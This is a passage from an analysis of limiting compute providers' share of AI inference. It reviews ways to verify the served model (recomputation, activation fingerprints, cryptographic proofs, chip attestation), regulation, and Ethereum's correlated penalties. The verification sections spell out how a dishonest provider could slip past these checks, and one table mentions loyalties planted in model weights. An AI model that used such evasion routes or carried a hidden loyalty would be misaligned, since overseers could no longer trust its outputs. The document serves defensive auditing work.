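The range is wide because the estimate multiplies several uncertain numbers. Epoch AI starts with the 4.98 million H100-equivalents that Google owned and assumes that 69 per cent of them were running. It attributes to DeepMind 35 per cent of the half that serves Google's cloud business and 57 per cent of the other half. The median is therefore

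4.98 × 0.69 × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.58 million.

Epoch AI admits that both of DeepMind's percentages involve significant guesswork. Its estimate for OpenAI is more precise because OpenAI has disclosed how much electrical power its computers use. Even so, for the end of 2024, an estimate based on OpenAI's cloud spending was 32 per cent higher than the one based on power.

All these figures include research and training, so even exact totals would not reveal shares of inference. Suppose DeepMind's total is exactly the median and the other four developers each use half of their compute for inference. DeepMind would then account for 19 per cent of the five developers' inference if it used a third of its compute for inference, and 32 per cent if it used two thirds.

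The calculation also treats the developers' figures as independent, although they share some sources of error. If Nvidia sold fewer chips than Epoch AI thinks, several of the estimates are too high, and correcting them would change the developers' shares less than their totals. A cap on compute providers would also cover everything run on Google's machines, including the Claude models, which Epoch AI counts as Anthropic's compute.

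### Recomputing a sample of answers

An auditor with a copy of the model can check an answer by repeating the computation, but can't rely on the two answers matching exactly. Tiny rounding differences, which depend on the hardware and on what else the machine is processing, can change a token, and one changed token alters everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which 1,000 identical requests to one model produced 80 different answers, even with random sampling turned off.

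Their method, Token-DiFR, allows for this. A language model gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a generator that always produces the same numbers from the same starting value, called a seed, and the customer and provider agree on the seed in advance. The auditor later feeds the question and the finished answer through its own copy of the model, adds the same noise and looks at which token it would have picked at each point. The gap between the auditor's choice (1) and the provider's (2) is

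(*ℓ*₁ + *Tg*₁) − (*ℓ*₂ + *Tg*₂),

where *ℓ* is the model's score, *g* is the noise and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how much the noise counts. The gap is zero when the two tokens match, which happens more than 98 per cent of the time with an honest provider. The auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold, which it sets by testing honest machines.

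At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, 300 tokens were enough to detect heavily compressed weights almost without error. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. If each grant decision includes a 100-token explanation, the auditor needs about three decisions to detect heavy compression and 10 to 50 for the subtler changes. When Karvonen and colleagues pooled results from different types of chip, the standard version of the test missed a slight rise in temperature in one of the three models.

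Recomputation costs the provider nothing. The auditor runs the model once for each answer it checks, which is faster than generating the answer. The auditor can also choose which answers to check after the provider has delivered them, so the provider can't behave well only on test questions, as it could in the audits that have caught substituted models so far. If a provider alters 20 decisions and the institution rechecks a random 5 per cent of all decisions, it has about a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of picking at least one altered decision. It may still miss the alteration, because the test averages over batches of tokens and one changed word in a short answer may barely move the average. Karvonen and colleagues recommend also watching for rare, very large gaps between the provider's answer and the recomputation.

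The main limitation is that the auditor needs the weights, so for a closed model only the developer or someone it trusts can do the check. The provider must also accept the customer's seed. Without that seed, the auditor can test only answers at temperature zero, where there is no noise, and a dishonest provider could serve the genuine model only at that setting. The test also doesn't identify whose machine did the work.

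### Fingerprints of the model's internal activity

While a model processes a token, it produces long lists of intermediate numbers called activations. These contain much more information than the token, so an auditor who can see them needs far fewer tokens. Sending them all would take a lot of bandwidth, because a single list usually has more than 4,000 entries.

Activation-DiFR, from the same paper, compresses the list. The provider multiplies the activations *a* by a random matrix *P*, which reduces thousands of numbers to a few, and sends the result with the answer. The auditor runs the text through its own copy of the model to get activations *â*, multiplies them by the same matrix and measures the distance ‖*Pa* − *Pâ*‖. Random matrices of this kind roughly preserve distances, so activations that differ greatly remain far apart after compression.

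Two tokens were enough to detect heavily compressed weights. Detecting a subtler change took fingerprints of less than half a byte per token when the provider and auditor used the same type of chip, and about 7 bytes per token in the hardest case, when they used different types. The customer and provider don't need to agree on a seed.

However, a fingerprint shows only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it. A provider could write "reject" itself, run the genuine model over that answer and send a valid fingerprint. This would save no computing, so the method works well against a provider that wants to cut costs, but it offers little protection against one that wants to influence decisions. An institution worried about capture would also have to check how the tokens were chosen.

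### Cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof lets someone without the weights check an answer. In Solberg's system, Sable, the process has four steps.

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short code calculated from the weights. It cannot change the weights later without changing the code.
2. It runs a version of the model that uses only whole numbers, because whole-number arithmetic gives the same result on every machine.
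3. Its software turns every step of the computation into equations and proves that they all hold. It does this by answering random challenges, which it derives from the record of the proof itself so that it cannot choose easy ones.
4. The customer checks the proof against the commitment, the question, the seed and the complete answer.

Sable took 92.5 seconds on one graphics card to prove a 4,096-token request through a model with about 32 billion parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that an older system took about 15 minutes to prove a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. Checking Sable's proof took 19 seconds on one ordinary processor core. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, the chance that a false proof passes is negligible, about 2⁻¹⁰³.

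The proof costs 6.4 cents, and making it takes 41 to 50 times as long as the inference. Proving every decision would therefore be expensive, but proving a random one in 50 would only about double the computing bill. The whole-number model differs slightly from the original. Its top-ranked token matched the original's at 86 per cent of positions, but whole-number versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics.

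Each of Sable's proofs leaks a little information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs leak enough to expose a closed model. Anthropic's FlashProve, which Solberg describes, hides the weights, but by default it checks only one token per proof, and a shortened answer passes as a complete one. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, puts its proving time at 71 to 93 times what an ordinary system needs to read the same text.

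Song's own design proves random samples of the computation and leaves the provider's normal software unchanged. At the default settings, a provider could replace just under half the tokens in every answer and still pass. Song chose the defaults to catch cruder cheating, such as sending whole requests to a cheaper model, and notes that mixing two models within each answer would require keeping both loaded and would save at most half the cost. Tolerating that much substitution is a serious gap for grant decisions, because one word can reverse the result. Lowering the tolerance to 10 per cent raises the number of samples from 315 to 2,073 and makes the proof about 6.6 times as expensive.

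None of these proofs identifies the machine that ran the computation. As Song notes, a proof shows that the provider has a valid record of the computation, and any chip could have produced that record. A provider close to its cap could pass the work to another company, or do another company's work, and every proof would still be valid.

### Attestation by the chip

Some chips can sign a statement about the software they are running, using a secret key that the manufacturer gives each chip. When a protected machine starts, the hardware calculates a code from the software it loads. The customer sends a random number, and the chip signs a report containing the code and that number, which shows that the report is new. The customer checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate and compares the code with the one for the approved software. To establish which model is running, the approved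 software must also check the weights. The customer then sends its data in encrypted form.

According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), Nvidia's protected AI chips need a protected CPU alongside them, and most of the overhead comes from encrypting the traffic between the two. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured throughput losses of about 1 to 3 per cent on a well-configured system and 30 to 40 per cent with standard software settings. Both work for Confidential.ai, which has an interest in this technology. Of the four methods, attestation adds by far the least overhead for checking every answer, and it works with closed models.

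Attestation has no statistical error rate, because a signature is either valid or not. The risk is that someone breaks the hardware protection and signs false reports, and researchers have published attacks that defeat some of these protections. In 2025, *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* still concluded that attestation was the most robust defence against substituted models, but it predates the cryptographic proofs that need less computation.

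An ordinary attestation also doesn't reveal where the chip is or who operates it. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) propose a way to add this information. Many servers contain a second security chip, for which the cloud company can issue a certificate. Their method checks that the reports from both chips come from the same machine, so a customer can confirm that its work runs in, say, a Google data centre. They built a working version on Google's cloud with Intel processors.

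The customer then has to trust the cloud company as well as the chip maker. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose more from a damaged reputation than it could gain by attacking its own machines. That is reasonable for their purpose of stopping someone from secretly running protected software on a machine at home. It helps less with a cap, because a provider over its limit would want to hide machines and could decline to certify them or register them under another company's name. A certificate can confirm that a machine belongs to Google, but a machine without one may still be Google's. An institution could refuse all uncertified machines, but it would still have to find out who owns each company that issues certificates.

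| Method | What it establishes | Cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recomputation | The answers fit the claimed model and seed | One run of the model per checked answer | Small changes to short answers, the operator |
| Fingerprints | The claimed model processed the text | The same, plus a few bytes per token at most | Who wrote the text, the operator |
| Cryptographic proof (Sable) | The whole-number model produced the answer | 41 to 50 times the inference | The operator |
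| Attestation | Approved software ran on a genuine chip | 1 to 3% of throughput if well configured | The operator, and whether the hardware is secure |

### How ready are these tools?

In September 2026, Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing inference. Six monitor it, seven verify what happened and seven enforce rules. He rated the readiness of each on a four-point scale. Fifteen use technology already in commercial use, such as counting tokens, identifying customers and limiting how many requests each customer can make. Two, including attestation, could be ready in two to three years. Two more, including cryptographic proof, need perhaps five to ten years of research, and the last, measuring the energy each request uses, is speculative.

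A top rating means only that a major provider uses the underlying technology, which may not be good enough for a regulator. For example, providers record the region they send a request to, and Ansari rates this as deployable, but the record doesn't show which hardware processed the request. None of the 20 mechanisms measures or limits a provider's share, and the rate limits in the list restrict customers.

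Ansari then rated each mechanism against 12 kinds of adversary, combining three levels of capability with four roles: the developer, the deployer that runs the model, the user, and someone who retrains it. He rated 17 of the 20 mechanisms inadequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer and three partial: attestation, signed records of an AI agent's actions, and rate limits. Most of the mechanisms depend on a trustworthy platform, and a state can build its own platform. Attestation and signed records were adequate against a deployer of medium capability. A large cloud company that wanted to hide its share probably falls between these two deployers, since it controls its own platform but is subject to courts and auditors.

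These ratings are one person's judgement. A second rater scored seven of the 20 mechanisms for readiness, agreed exactly on five and differed by one point on the other two. The weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, is 0.74, or 0.53 if all disagreements count equally. Nobody else rated the mechanisms against the 12 adversaries. Ansari took the evidence from the documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon as it stood in May 2026, which he searched by keyword and did not read in full. He left out Microsoft's service because it largely resells OpenAI's models. The review predates the November papers on cryptographic proof. They may justify a better rating for open models, though a proof that takes more than 40 times as long as the inference is still too slow for routine use.

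### An institution's log and a regulator's records

An institution can calculate each provider's share of its own inference from a log of its requests. The log should record the time, provider, model, number of tokens and decision for each request. The institution knows the total because it sent every request. It relies on its suppliers mainly to tell it who operates the machines and how many hidden reasoning tokens the models used. If its cap counts decisions, it doesn't need the token count.

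A regulator that collected records from the whole market would have to remove duplicates, because the same request could appear in the records of a reseller, a host and a model developer. The regulator could also compare providers' reports with their customers' invoices. A provider near its cap has a reason to report fewer tokens to the regulator but more to customers who pay by the token, so a mismatch would be a warning sign. Kakkad and colleagues add that signed receipts for each request make auditing easier, although they don't prove the machine did the work.

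No invoices exist for inference that a company runs for itself, such as the AI summaries in Google's search results. Electricity meters would give the regulator a rough upper limit on the amount of inference, but they can't separate inference from training. As Ansari notes, a request can start in one country and run in a data centre in another, for a company based in a third, so it may be unclear which regulator can demand the records.

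A regulator can calculate market shares from totals alone, such as the number of tokens each provider processed per model per day. But an auditor checking which model produced the answers needs to see the questions and answers themselves, which may include confidential grant applications. Ansari says monitoring individual requests is more like surveillance of communications than financial reporting, and that it is unresolved whether existing privacy law would allow it in enough detail. Privacy protections can also leave an auditor with no records to check. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, but some customers have arranged for it to keep none of theirs. An institution can preserve the evidence by keeping its own encrypted copies, and give the auditor only a random sample.

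Providers also have secrets to protect. Daily totals would show competitors how busy a provider's machines are and how fast its business is growing, which may be why Epoch AI has to guess at DeepMind's figures. A regulator could keep the totals confidential and publish only whether each provider is above or below the cap. Checking a closed model is more delicate, because the auditor needs either the weights or a proof that hides them. Song points out that if an honest provider sometimes fails to produce such a proof, and the failures depend on the model's hidden computations, an observer can learn about the model from the pattern of failures.

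## Could a cap do harm, and what else limits a provider's leverage?

A cap on each provider's share of inference can push work onto weaker models, expose confidential files to more companies and leave chips idle during a shortage. Idle chips are a risk only if a government caps the whole market, and an institution that caps its own suppliers can limit the other two harms. Other measures work better than a cap against some kinds of influence.

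### Weaker models and less secure operators

Suppose one provider's model is right 90 per cent of the time and every other provider's is right 80 per cent of the time. Without a cap, an institution that uses only the best provider makes 100 mistakes in 1,000 decisions. With a 30 per cent cap, it makes 30 mistakes on the 300 decisions that stay with that provider and 140 on the other 700, or 170 in all. The cap causes these 70 extra mistakes whether or not the provider would ever have captured the institution.

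The best reply is that the cap applies to the company operating the machines, not to the model. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude, so an institution could use Claude for every decision and split the work equally among the three. That would satisfy a cap of 34 per cent but not one of 30 per cent. The objection still holds where the best model runs on only one company's machines. The institution then has to accept more mistakes, raise the cap or save that model for the hardest cases.

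A cap could also send work to operators with poor security. An institution can prevent this by setting minimum standards first and dividing the work only among providers that meet them. If too few qualify, it should raise the cap rather than lower the standards.

### More companies with access to files and weights

Suppose each provider has a 2 per cent chance of a serious data breach in a given year, independently of the others. With four providers, the chance of at least one breach is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8 per cent. If the institution sends each grant application to only one provider, the chance that a particular application leaks is still 2 per cent. But if a panel spread over all four providers judges every application, that chance rises to about 7.8 per cent. An institution can limit this risk by using one provider for routine cases and a panel for appeals and large awards, but it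 then loses the panel's protection in routine cases.

Splitting the work doesn't protect a closed model's weights in the same way, because a thief can copy them by breaking into any one host. Using four hosts instead of one therefore raises the risk of theft from 2 to 7.8 per cent, however the institution divides its caseload. Chips that shield data from the operator would reduce both risks. The risk of weight theft doesn't apply to open-weight models, because their weights are already public.

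### Collusion between firms at the limit

Under a 30 per cent cap, two providers at the limit have 60 per cent of the decisions between them. If a majority should require at least *c* providers acting together, the cap can be no higher than

1 / (2(*c* − 1)).

The cap is 25 per cent for three providers and about 17 per cent for four, which requires at least six providers. Even then, providers with the same interest may not need to agree to act alike. Two cloud companies that both compete with an applicant could each decide to turn it down.

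A cap still forces a provider that wants a majority to find a partner, who could refuse or expose the plan. This makes a secret takeover harder, but it doesn't hinder a government that can give orders to all the providers at once.

A badly designed cap can also give a provider leverage it didn't have before. With four providers and a 30 per cent cap, the institution needs all four, because any three can do at most 90 per cent of the work. In the earlier price example, the provider charging 1.60 could raise its price to 3.00, and the institution would have to pay it for the last tenth of the work or break its own rule. A fifth provider removes this problem if there is enough capacity.

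### Idle chips during a shortage

Suppose a market has capacity for 100 units of inference and customers want 95. One provider has 40 units of capacity and the others have 60. If a government limits each provider to 30 per cent of the inference actually supplied, the largest may supply at most

0.3 × 60 / 0.7 ≈ 25.7 units.

The market then supplies 85.7 units, leaving more than 9 units of demand unmet while 14 units of capacity sit idle. Prices would probably rise, and small institutions might be the first to lose service.

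A government could let the largest provider lease the machines a cap leaves idle to independent operators, or apply the cap only to new capacity. Leasing would take time to arrange, and a cap on new capacity would act slowly. A cap that an institution sets for itself wastes no chips, because other customers can use the capacity it doesn't use. This is a strong reason to prefer such caps, at least while computing capacity is scarce.

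### The case for a few large providers

The most serious objection to a cap is that concentration helps governments oversee AI. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale AI is easy to detect, because it needs thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, and that computing power is easy to measure. Governments could use this to see who is developing advanced AI, direct compute towards beneficial projects and stop reckless ones. All of this is easier with fewer companies to watch. Five hyperscalers own 71 per cent of the world's AI compute. If every owner were the size of CoreWeave, a regulator would have to oversee 19 companies to cover the same share.

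Large companies can also afford better security and more careful checks on customers. If a cap sent inference to dozens of small hosts, someone planning a cyberattack would have more places to look for a careless one.

The weakness of this argument is that the same power can be used for any purpose. In June 2026 an order to one company cut off customers around the world from two leading models. Sastry and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend excluding small-scale computing, protecting privacy, limiting compute controls to risks that governments must prevent in advance, reviewing the controls regularly and attaching procedural safeguards to all of them. An institution may need both these guardrails, which restrain the government, and a share cap, which restrains the companies.

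A moderate cap conflicts with regulation less than it seems to. An institution with a 30 per cent cap needs four or five providers, all of which could be large companies that a regulator already supervises. With a 5 per cent cap, it would need at least 20, and the objection would be much stronger.

Alex Chalmers, in Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, argues that dispersing power also requires rules to hold the arrangement together. He criticises proposals to replace corporate AI with small, community-owned models. Someone would still have to pay for the machines, set common standards and settle disputes, and a well-organised minority could capture the communities.

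Chalmers draws on the political economist Elinor Ostrom, who studied how people manage shared fisheries, forests and water. In eastern Spain, local associations of farmers divide each canal's water, and a tribunal in Valencia has settled disputes between communities for at least five centuries. The lasting arrangements Ostrom found often had several layers, so when one failed, the others kept working. A cap also needs an upper layer to decide who counts as one provider and to hear appeals, as the disputes over the Internet Computer's node providers showed.

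Chalmers recommends many independent checks on how people use AI. A medical licensing body could refuse to certify an unsafe tool, an insurer could charge more for risky use, and a purchasing officer could reject a product that falls short of professional standards. By the same logic, an insurer could charge an AI-run institution more if one provider handled most of its decisions. Chalmers concedes that no number of such bodies can undo concentration in the production of frontier models. A reader commented that professions also have their own interests and might call AI unsafe to protect their jobs.

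### A backup that works

An institution that mainly fears refusal may need only a second provider it can switch to. Suppose its main provider is unavailable 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. With an equally reliable, independent backup, both would be down at once for less than an hour a year. But if half of each provider's outages come from a cloud company they share, both would be down at once for about 44 hours. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* describes a single cloud outage in October 2025 that affected numerous financial firms.

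Shelby (2026), in *The AI Resilience Gap*, argues that a documented fallback is a control only if the institution funds it and practises using it. His example is a bank that moves most of its call-centre work to an AI assistant. The call centre is a backup as long as it has enough trained staff. If the bank later cuts those staff to save money, it no longer has a backup, even if its records list one. Shelby therefore classifies AI systems by how much a service depends on them and how easily the firm could replace them, and gives most attention to those that are both critical and irreplaceable.

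Automatic switching also misses gradual decline, because a model that gets worse still answers on time and a monitor that checks only for outages doesn't detect the problem. Shelby recommends regularly testing the model on questions with known answers and setting in advance the threshold at which the institution treats it as failed. But a provider that alters only the decisions it cares about would still pass these tests.

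Using several providers all the time makes the backups more reliable, because daily work tests them. The payments company Form3 runs its service on several clouds at once so that payments continue if one fails, according to The Paypers' *HM Treasury names five new UK CTPs*. A cap has a similar benefit because it makes the institution keep using its alternatives.

Reserving machines and running an open-weight model on them limits a provider's leverage further, because no supplier can withdraw the model and the institution doesn't have to compete for capacity in a shortage. But this is expensive for a small institution. A server with eight chips at $3 an hour each costs about $17,500 a month, more than the $10,000 that the foundation in the earlier examples spends on all its inference. Several institutions could share a server, but they would depend on whoever runs it. An institution that owns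 its server doesn't depend on a company to rent it one, but it needs staff to run it.

### Portability, neutrality and public compute

Portability makes leaving cheaper, which limits how far the current provider can raise its price. If better preparation cut the foundation's cost of moving from $60,000 to $12,000, the largest price rise it would accept would fall from $2,500 a month to $500. The institution can prepare by keeping its instructions, past decisions and test cases in formats that any provider can use. Shelby also recommends routing all requests through a common interface, so that changing the model doesn't mean rewriting everything around it. Mondaq's *Frontier AI And Cyber Resilience* reports that the Bank of England published similar advice in September 2026 for firms that use AI in cyber defence.

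The law can also limit a provider's leverage. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, requires cloud companies to help customers move their data and applications elsewhere. But no law can make a different model judge cases in the same way, and being able to move data is of little use if no other provider has spare capacity.

A neutrality duty would require providers to serve lawful customers on equal terms. It would cover refusals like the one Windsurf faced, but violations would be hard to prove. Anthropic cited both a commercial reason and a shortage of capacity, and a regulator would have to decide which one explained the refusal. The EU's neutrality rules for internet access have a comparable exception for congestion. A duty to serve would also need exceptions for dangerous uses, and a provider could misuse those to refuse a customer it disliked. The duty would not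 address a provider that secretly reads or alters the work.

Public compute would give institutions a supplier with no commercial reason to favour or exclude them, but existing public systems are small. Isambard-AI, a British national supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips roughly comparable to the H100, or about 0.1 per cent of Google's computing capacity. It could still serve many grant-makers, but it was built for research. A public system also gives the government a more direct hold over the institutions that use it, so an institution that fears political pressure would find it useful as a second supplier but risky as its only one.

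### Supervising critical suppliers

Financial regulators have chosen to supervise important suppliers instead of capping their market shares. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) lets three EU regulators name critical technology suppliers and supervise them directly. They named the first 19 in November 2025, including Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud and Microsoft, according to Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025).

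DORA also requires every financial firm to keep a register of its IT service contracts and report it each year, as Mondaq's *ESMA Published Its Work Programme For 2027* explains. Regulators could combine the registers to see whether hundreds of firms depend on one supplier, which no single firm can see. An association of AI-run institutions could keep a similar register without any new law.

Britain has a parallel regime. The UK government's *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* announced the first four critical third parties, subsidiaries of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Oracle. Since 13 July 2026, three regulators have been able to demand information from them, assess their resilience and enforce rules. *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026) reports that the Treasury added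 BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 on 17 November, bringing the total to nine.

None of the nine is primarily an AI developer, although several host AI models. Yet *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) found third-party AI in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems. *EU-Aufseher erwarten direkte Finanzaufsicht für KI-Firmen* (Seyfferth, 2026) reports that EU regulators expect AI companies to come under direct DORA supervision, which may close that gap, at least in the EU. In 2027 the European Commission will also ask the regulators for advice on the criteria for naming critical suppliers.

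Supervision lets a supplier keep growing, so it avoids idle chips and forced moves to weaker models. It has three limits. First, British oversight covers only the resilience of services to financial firms, according to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), and the firms remain responsible for contingency plans. An AI-run grant-maker or betting market would probably get no direct protection. Second, resilience rules aim to keep a service running, and a service can run reliably while quietly favouring someone. Third, most of the large suppliers are American. *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (Clancy and Pielichata, 2026) reports that European regulators' control over cloud providers could still be limited. A January 2026 agreement between British and EU regulators, described in Insurance Journal's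 *UK Regulators Agree Deal to Coordinate With EU* (2026), improves their cooperation but doesn't bind the US government.

It is too early to tell how well either regime works. The first annual report under DORA attributed about a third of IT failures to third parties (Walker 2026, *Third parties cause third of ICT failures, Dora report shows*), but one year's figure can't show whether supervision reduced those failures.

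### Penalising validators that fail together

All these measures require someone to know who the suppliers are. In March 2024 Vitalik Buterin proposed one for Ethereum that doesn't, in *Supporting decentralized staking through more anti-correlation incentives*. A large operator often runs many validators on one computer or internet connection, so those validators tend to fail together. If the network charges more for joint failures, large operators pay more, whatever names they use.

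Buterin first checked that validators with the same operator do fail together. He counted pairs of validators that missed a vote at the same time and belonged to the same known operator. For brief failures he found 14.9 million such pairs, compared with 8.4 million when he replaced each validator with a random one that had a similar failure rate. For longer failures the difference was much smaller, 6.5 million against 6.0 million.

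Ethereum's validators vote in short time slots. Buterin suggested multiplying the penalty for a missed vote by

*p* = missed votes in this slot / average missed votes in the last 32 slots,

up to a maximum of 4. Suppose 30 validators normally miss each slot. If a broken connection takes 90 more offline, all belonging to one operator, *p* rises to 120/30 = 4 and each of them pays four times the usual penalty. A home validator that fails alone raises *p* only to 31/30 ≈ 1.03.

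The effect was modest in Buterin's simulation. Small operators' penalties fell from 1.42 to 1.40 times those of large operators in one version, and from 1.17 to 1.10 times in another. A home validator replied that Buterin had overlooked a large operator's main advantage, that one team can look after any number of separate machines with one set of monitoring tools.

The formal proposal, dapplion, Wahrstätter and colleagues (2024), in *EIP-7716*, now has a much harsher formula. If *o* is the share of stake offline in a slot and *a* is its recent moving average, the penalty factor is

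1 + 765(*o* − *a*), up to a maximum of 256.

| Stake that fails together | Penalty factor at the start | Loss from a 24-hour outage |
|---|---|---|
| A single small validator | about 1 | about 1 day of rewards |
| 1% | 9 | about half a week of rewards |
| 10% | 78 | about 3.6 weeks of rewards |
| 20% | 154 | about 7 weeks of rewards |

The loss grows more slowly than the factor because the factor multiplies only part of the loss. An operator with a tenth of all stake would lose about 9,000 ether if all its machines failed for a day. If it ran ten separate setups that failed on widely spaced days, it would lose about 120 ether each time, or 1,200 in total. Registering under ten names would not reduce the loss if the machines still failed together.

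But one owner would still control all ten setups. Buterin acknowledged this and thought it very hard or impossible for the protocol itself to reward independent control. The penalty also doesn't apply to validators that vote on time. If a compute provider altered three of a panel's five answers and returned them on time, none of its machines would be offline, so its factor would be 1, the same as an honest provider's.

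An institution could instead penalise shared wrong answers, but it would need to know which answers were wrong. If it took the majority's answer as correct and a dishonest provider controlled three of five votes, the institution would penalise the two honest validators. Honest models also share many errors, so the rule would penalise them even when nobody cheated.

The penalty can also hurt bystanders. Under the current draft, a small validator that is offline for six hours while 40 per cent of the network is down would lose about three weeks of rewards. Validators in regions with poor connections could suffer too. Someone who can make other people's machines fail together, such as the cloud company that rents them out, could use the penalty to hurt those people. The proposal destroys the penalty money instead of sharing it among the remaining validators, so at least nobody earns it by causing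 an outage.

No network has yet tested the idea on everyday failures. In September 2026, the Ethereum Foundation's *EF Protocol* (2026) recommended leaving it out of the planned Hegotá upgrade, partly to keep the upgrade small, and *EIP-8081* (Beiko, Stokes and colleagues, 2025) lists it as declined. Ethereum already has a heavier correlated penalty for serious misconduct, but that penalty has not persuaded large operators to limit their own size, according to the forum post *How (optional, non-KYC) validator metadata can improve staking decentralization*.

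For an AI-run institution, joint failures may be more useful as evidence of a shared dependency than as grounds for a penalty. If three supposedly separate suppliers keep going down in the same hour, they probably use the same cloud company, and the institution can ask them about it.

### Which instrument fits which kind of influence?

A cap on seats or votes is the best single remedy for only two of the seven kinds of influence a compute provider can have.

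| What the provider does | Best instrument | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses or rations service | Tested failover with reserved capacity | An independent second provider and regular practice | An order that binds every supplier in a country |
| Raises prices or changes terms | Portability | Instructions, records and tests that work elsewhere | A shortage, or a model that only one provider offers |
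| Serves a weaker model | Rechecking a random sample of answers | A copy of the weights, or a proof from the provider | Closed models whose developers don't cooperate |
| Reads deliberations | Shielded chips, or the institution's own machines | Secure hardware and staff who can check it | Flaws in the hardware |
| Alters requests or answers | A limit on each provider's seats on a panel, plus rechecking | Knowledge of who operates each machine | Collusion, and cases that no panel judges |
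| Plants a loyalty in the weights | Models from several developers, with a limit on each model's share | Separate training and comparison across many cases | Biases that the models share |
| Votes with its compute | A cap on votes, counted by beneficial owner | Ownership checks | Hidden owners and informal alliances |
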